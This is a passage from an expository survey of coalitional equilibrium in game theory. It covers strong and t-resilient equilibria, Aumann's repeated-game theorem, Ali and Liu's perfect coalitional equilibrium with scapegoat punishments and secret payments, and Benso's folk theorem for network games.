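In random games where every coalition is allowed to deviate, coalitions can gain much more by deviating from the strategies the learning algorithms produce than from the MASE. But the best coarse correlated equilibrium, a correlated strategy from which no single player can gain by committing to one action in advance, comes close to the MASE. So in these games, choosing carefully among strategies that individuals accept gives most of the available protection against coalitions. In larger games where each player interacts with only some of the others, the learned strategies become more vulnerable to deviations by pairs as the game grows.

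### Equilibria with a cap on coalition size

Limiting coalitions to a few members leaves fewer deviations to check, but it does not make the search easy. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Rahn and Schäfer that, in games where players on a graph gain by matching their neighbours' choices, deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete even when coalitions have a fixed maximum size. If the graph is a tree, a strong equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time.

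*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* studies approximate equilibria when coalitions of up to t players can deviate, for fixed t. It covers both t-strong equilibrium and the stricter t-resilient equilibrium, in which no member of such a coalition can gain from a joint deviation, even one that hurts other members. If payoffs are "multi-concave", meaning concave in the combined strategies of any t players, the paper shows that finding these approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium in general games. There is no known fast general method for PPAD-complete problems. Without multi-concavity, deciding whether a t-resilient equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general.

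Multi-concavity alone does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs 1 + 3q − p and 1 + 3p − q are linear in the players' probabilities of cooperating, p and q, so they are multi-concave, yet no profile is stable against deviations both by single players and by the pair. For capped coalitions to be no harder to handle than single players, a game must also meet some condition that guarantees existence.

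## Repeated games and networks: which coalitions matter over time

When the same players meet repeatedly, the others can punish a coalition later for deviating, which is impossible in a game played once. How much the list of permissible coalitions matters then depends on whether threats that deter each player alone also deter players who deviate together.

### Aumann's theorem

The oldest result on this question is in the paper that introduced strong equilibrium, Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959). Aumann showed that the average payoffs at strong equilibria of an endlessly repeated game are the payoffs in the β-core of the one-shot game. These are the payoffs for which no coalition can guarantee all its members more, even when it can reply to what outsiders do.

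The theorem relies on the fact that a strategy in a repeated game is a rule for responding to past play. When a coalition deviates, the players outside it keep their strategies fixed but can still change their actions, so strong equilibrium allows them to punish the deviation.

Suppose the players agree to repeat a profile in the β-core, and a coalition S departs from it. The outsiders can switch permanently to a joint action against which S cannot make all its members better off. Even if S varies its play, its average payoffs are ones it could have reached in a single play by randomising jointly, so some member does not gain. Now suppose the players' average payoffs lie outside the β-core. Some coalition then has a profitable reply to every joint action of the outsiders. Since it knows their strategies, it can predict their actions in each period and reply so that all its members do better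 for ever.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium when played once, but it has one when repeated. Under a strategy known as grim trigger, both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for ever. If only long-run averages count, a lone defector averages 1 instead of 3, and the two players cannot both get more than 3 by deviating together. Repetition does not help in the vote on dividing a dollar, where the β-core is empty because any two players can vote together every time and share the dollar.

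The theorem allows the outsiders to make threats they would not want to carry out, and the coalition to commit to a plan for the whole future. *Refinements of the β-core and the strong equilibrium and the Aumann proposition* (1988) requires the outsiders' strategies to be a best response to the coalition's new ones, and changes the β-core to match. It proves a weaker result, that the modified strong equilibria lie inside the modified β-core, but does not show that the two coincide.

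### Agreements that last one period

Ali and Liu limit the coalition's commitment instead. In their perfect coalitional equilibrium, a coalition can agree on what to do now but not on what its members will do later. A plan specifies, for every history of play, what the players should do next. Let U_i(h) be player i's discounted payoff from following the plan after history h, multiplied by 1 − δ so that a payoff of 3 in every period is worth 3. Then:

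> A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if, after every history h, no coalition C can bring about an outcome a in the current period such that (1 − δ)g_i(a) + δU_i(h′) > U_i(h) for every i in C, where h′ is the history that records this deviation and who made it.

In a strategic game, the members of C can change their actions together, with the outsiders' actions fixed for that period only. If δ is 0, the definition gives the strong equilibria of the one-shot game. Single players count as coalitions, so in a strategic game every plan that meets the definition is also a subgame perfect equilibrium.

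Grim trigger fails this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After a defection, both players are supposed to defect forever and get 1 each, but the pair would rather cooperate for a period and get 3 each. A punishment that hurts everyone equally gives everyone the same reason to cancel it, and Ali and Liu prove a general version of this point. If a plan for a repeated symmetric game has all the players act alike after every history, it can be a perfect coalitional equilibrium only if the one-shot game has a strong equilibrium that gives the highest payoff available when everyone acts alike.

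A punishment that hurts only the defector works better. Suppose that after player 1 defects, player 1 must cooperate for one period while player 2 defects, and then both cooperate again. If player 1 refuses, the punishment starts over. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting but loses 3 in the next period, so defecting is not worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3. By the same calculation, refusing the punishment is not worthwhile either. Player 2 will not agree to cancel the punishment, because it gives player 2 a payoff of 4, the highest in the game. If the two ever deviate together, the plan treats a player who did not gain in that period as the defector.

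In the division game, the change in commitment makes equal shares stable if players are patient enough, even though every pair may deviate. Suppose any two players can pass any division in each period, and the plan is to share the dollar equally. If two players pass something else, the one with the smaller share of the new division gets nothing from then on, and the other two get half each. If a coalition later upsets this arrangement, one of its members who had been getting half is punished in the same way, and if possible this is a member whose share did not rise. That player gets at most the whole dollar once and then loses half a dollar in every later period, so the threat is sufficient if δ is at least 1/2.

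The same repeated game has no stable outcome under Aumann's concept because two players can commit to voting together forever. That assumption suits a disciplined party or a formal alliance, while Ali and Liu's suits people who make a new deal for each vote.

### Scapegoats and shared interests

Ali and Liu prove that such schemes work in general. If no two players have equivalent utilities, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than their minmax. A player's minmax is the lowest payoff the others can force on them if they respond optimally. Two players have equivalent utilities if one's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's plus a constant.

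The classic "folk theorem", which considers only deviations by single players, has the same conclusion. When players are patient, allowing every coalition to deviate therefore rules out almost no further outcomes. A coalition needs the consent of all its members, so deterring one is enough. The plan assigns each possible coalition a scapegoat from among its members. If the coalition deviates, the other players punish the scapegoat as if that member had deviated alone.

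The choice between strong and coalition-proof equilibrium also matters much less when players are patient, because Ali and Liu's coalition-proof version of their concept then allows the same payoffs.

Scapegoating fails when the members have identical interests. In Nash's "example of instability", both players get 1 at one profile and 0 at every other. Let w be the lowest payoff at any perfect coalitional equilibrium. The pair can always move to the good profile for one period, which gives each player at least (1 − δ) + δw. So w ≥ (1 − δ) + δw, which implies w ≥ 1. Subgame perfect equilibrium, by contrast, allows every payoff from 0 to 1.

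Ali and Liu then change the payoffs at one of the bad profiles to −ε for player 1 and ε for player 2. However small ε is, patient players can now have equilibrium payoffs near 0. A short calculation shows that the patience required depends on ε, so the power of coalitions is less fragile than this result suggests. Let w_1 and w_2 be the two players' lowest equilibrium payoffs, and suppose both are below 1.

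- When player 1 gets w_1, player 2 must be the one who refuses to move to the good profile. Player 2 never gets more than 2ε above player 1, so w_1 + 2ε ≥ (1 − δ) + δw_2.
- When player 2 gets w_2, player 1 must be the one who refuses. Player 1 never gets more than player 2, so w_2 ≥ (1 − δ) + δw_1.

Together these give w_1 ≥ 1 − 2ε/(1 − δ²). If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.9, neither player can get less than about 0.89. With the same ε, payoffs near 0 require δ to be about 0.99. Players whose interests nearly coincide are therefore hard to divide unless they are extremely patient.

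The theory also assumes that everyone shares one expectation about future play and that a deviating coalition cannot change it. But people who can meet to plan one vote can usually discuss the next one too, and may agree to drop a punishment. Theories of renegotiation cover that possibility, mostly for cases where all players renegotiate together.

### Greenberg's cautious coalitions

In 1989, Joseph Greenberg analysed repeated games without assuming that players share a single expectation about how play will continue. His approach uses a standard of behaviour, which lists the acceptable paths of play after every history. A coalition rejects a path only if it can deviate at some point so that every acceptable continuation makes all its members better off. The standard is stable if the acceptable paths are exactly those that no coalition rejects, and "nondiscriminating" if the list is the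 same after every history. For deviations by single players, Greenberg proved that the largest stable, nondiscriminating standard consists of the subgame perfect equilibrium paths. He proposed a version for coalitions but proved no general result about it.

Ali and Liu (2026) show in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* that, in repeated strategic games, the paths of perfect coalitional equilibria form the largest stable, nondiscriminating standard of behavior for coalitions.

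The two concepts agree, even though Greenberg's coalitions fear the worst while Ali and Liu's know what will follow. This is because a cautious coalition does not deviate if one acceptable continuation would leave one of its members no better off, and a plan can prescribe that continuation. The proof uses one punishment path for each player. A path belongs to an equilibrium exactly when there are such punishments that deter at least one member of every deviating coalition, both on the path and during the punishments.

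### What the others can see

Scapegoating requires the other players to know who deviated and, if the deviators can pay one another, who paid whom. In an example from Ali and Liu, a firm can buy everything it needs from either of two suppliers, and the trade is worth 10 per period. In the one-shot game the firm keeps all 10, because it can always threaten to deal with only one supplier. Suppose that in the repeated game, with δ = 2/3, the firm is to get 4 and each supplier 3.

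*Payments are public.* If a separate deal between the firm and one supplier gives the firm at least 4, all later trade follows the one-shot outcome. The supplier gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, which is worth 2, less than 3, so it refuses. If the deal gives the firm less than 4, the others ignore it and the firm loses money, so the firm refuses.

When payments are secret, the others see the deal but not its terms, so they cannot tell which partner to punish. If every deal leads back to the one-shot outcome, the firm can give the supplier all 10 now and keep 10 in every later period. This is worth about 3.33 to the supplier and 6.67 to the firm, so both gain.

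No other punishment solves the problem. Ali and Liu prove that a coalition whose members can secretly pay each other must get at least as much in total as it could secure by acting as a single player. Here, the firm and either supplier must together get 10, which leaves nothing for the other supplier.

So the list of coalitions matters again, but it is now the list of groups that can make secret payments. In the division game, if every pair can pay secretly, each pair must get the whole dollar, which is impossible, so no equilibrium exists. If instead player 2 has a veto and only {1, 2} and {2, 3} can pay secretly, player 2 gets everything, as under Laraki's definition with those two pairs. It may be easier to find evidence of who can pay secretly than of who could ever coordinate, since contracts and confidentiality rules often show who can hide a payment.

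Ali and Liu apply the result to wages. If firms and workers are patient and can see past wages, they can sustain almost any division of the gains from employment. Workers can hold out together for high pay, or firms can agree not to poach. If only the employer and employee know a wage, the outcome must lie in the one-shot core, where identical workers each earn roughly what the last worker hired adds to output. Workers therefore stand to gain most from transparency when they are plentiful, and firms when workers are scarce. The theory does not predict which side will coordinate.

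### Players who see only their neighbours

Ali and Liu assume that everyone observes which coalition deviated. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players on a network who see only their neighbours' actions and can message only those neighbours. A player who deviates may be far from those who must help punish them.

Benso proves that the folk theorem for single deviators still holds if the network is 2-connected, meaning it stays connected when any one player is removed. The theorem also requires the set of payoffs above everyone's minmax to have an interior, so that the players can reward each punisher separately. Renault and Tomala had already shown that the theorem can fail on any other network. For example, if players 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line, player 3 hears about player 1 only through player 2 and cannot tell whether player 2 is lying.

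In a 2-connected network with at least three players, any two players lie on a common ring, so news can travel between them in two directions. Players who see a deviation report it to their neighbours repeatedly, and each message carries a new random number. If a player sends a false report, neighbours who detect the lie send its number around the ring in the opposite direction. Someone who receives a report from one side and its matching number from the other knows not to believe the report. In a ring of five, everyone knows who deviated within 15 periods, and punishment can then begin. The delay matters little to patient players.

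The proof allows at most one player to deviate or lie in each period. Two players acting together can defeat the method. In a ring of four, numbered in order, player 3 hears about player 1 only from players 2 and 4. If those two agree on a false report, nobody can contradict them to player 3. Benso conjectures that the method would still work against k simultaneous deviators if the network were 2k-connected. For two deviators, this would require every player to have at least four neighbours.

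### Which groups of neighbours?

Benso also asks which definition of equilibrium to use for coalitions in a network, and suggests that Laraki's may be among the most appropriate. The permissible coalitions would be the sets N_i, where N_i contains all the neighbours of player i. Benso leaves the details to future work, but two difficulties already appear in small networks.

First, N_i does not include player i. In a 2-connected network with at least three players, everyone has at least two neighbours, so no permissible coalition consists of a single player. An equilibrium therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose three players, all linked, play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives up 1 and hands each of the others 3. The permissible coalitions are the three pairs. Cooperation by all three is stable because two players who defect together each save 1 but lose 3. It is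 not a Nash equilibrium, since any player would gain 1 by defecting alone.

Adding the single players to the list restores the link with Nash equilibrium but leaves the one-shot game with no equilibrium, as in the two-player game. An equilibrium can exist again if the game is repeated.

The list can also contain the wrong pairs. In the ring of four, the neighbours of player 1 are players 2 and 4, and the neighbours of player 2 are players 1 and 3. The permissible coalitions are therefore {2, 4} and {1, 3}, whose members have no direct link, while players 1 and 2, who can talk, may not deviate together. The sets N_i identify the groups that could hide or invent a deviation by player i, but the cliques in the network are a better list of who can make agreements. In the ring of four, the cliques are the single players and the four linked pairs.

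Specifying which coalitions can deviate does not fully define an equilibrium. Laraki's definition lets a coalition commit to a strategy for the whole repeated game, as Aumann's does, whereas Benso's equilibrium must hold after every history in which players have deviated only one at a time. Benso also considers whether coalition members would share what they have seen, which affects the joint deviations open to them when they have observed different events. Laraki's definition does not address this.

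Combining the definition with Ali and Liu's one-period agreements would avoid the long commitments, but their scapegoat punishments work only if everyone learns who deviated. Linked players may also be able to pay each other secretly, and secret payments make a coalition hard to punish in Ali and Liu's model.
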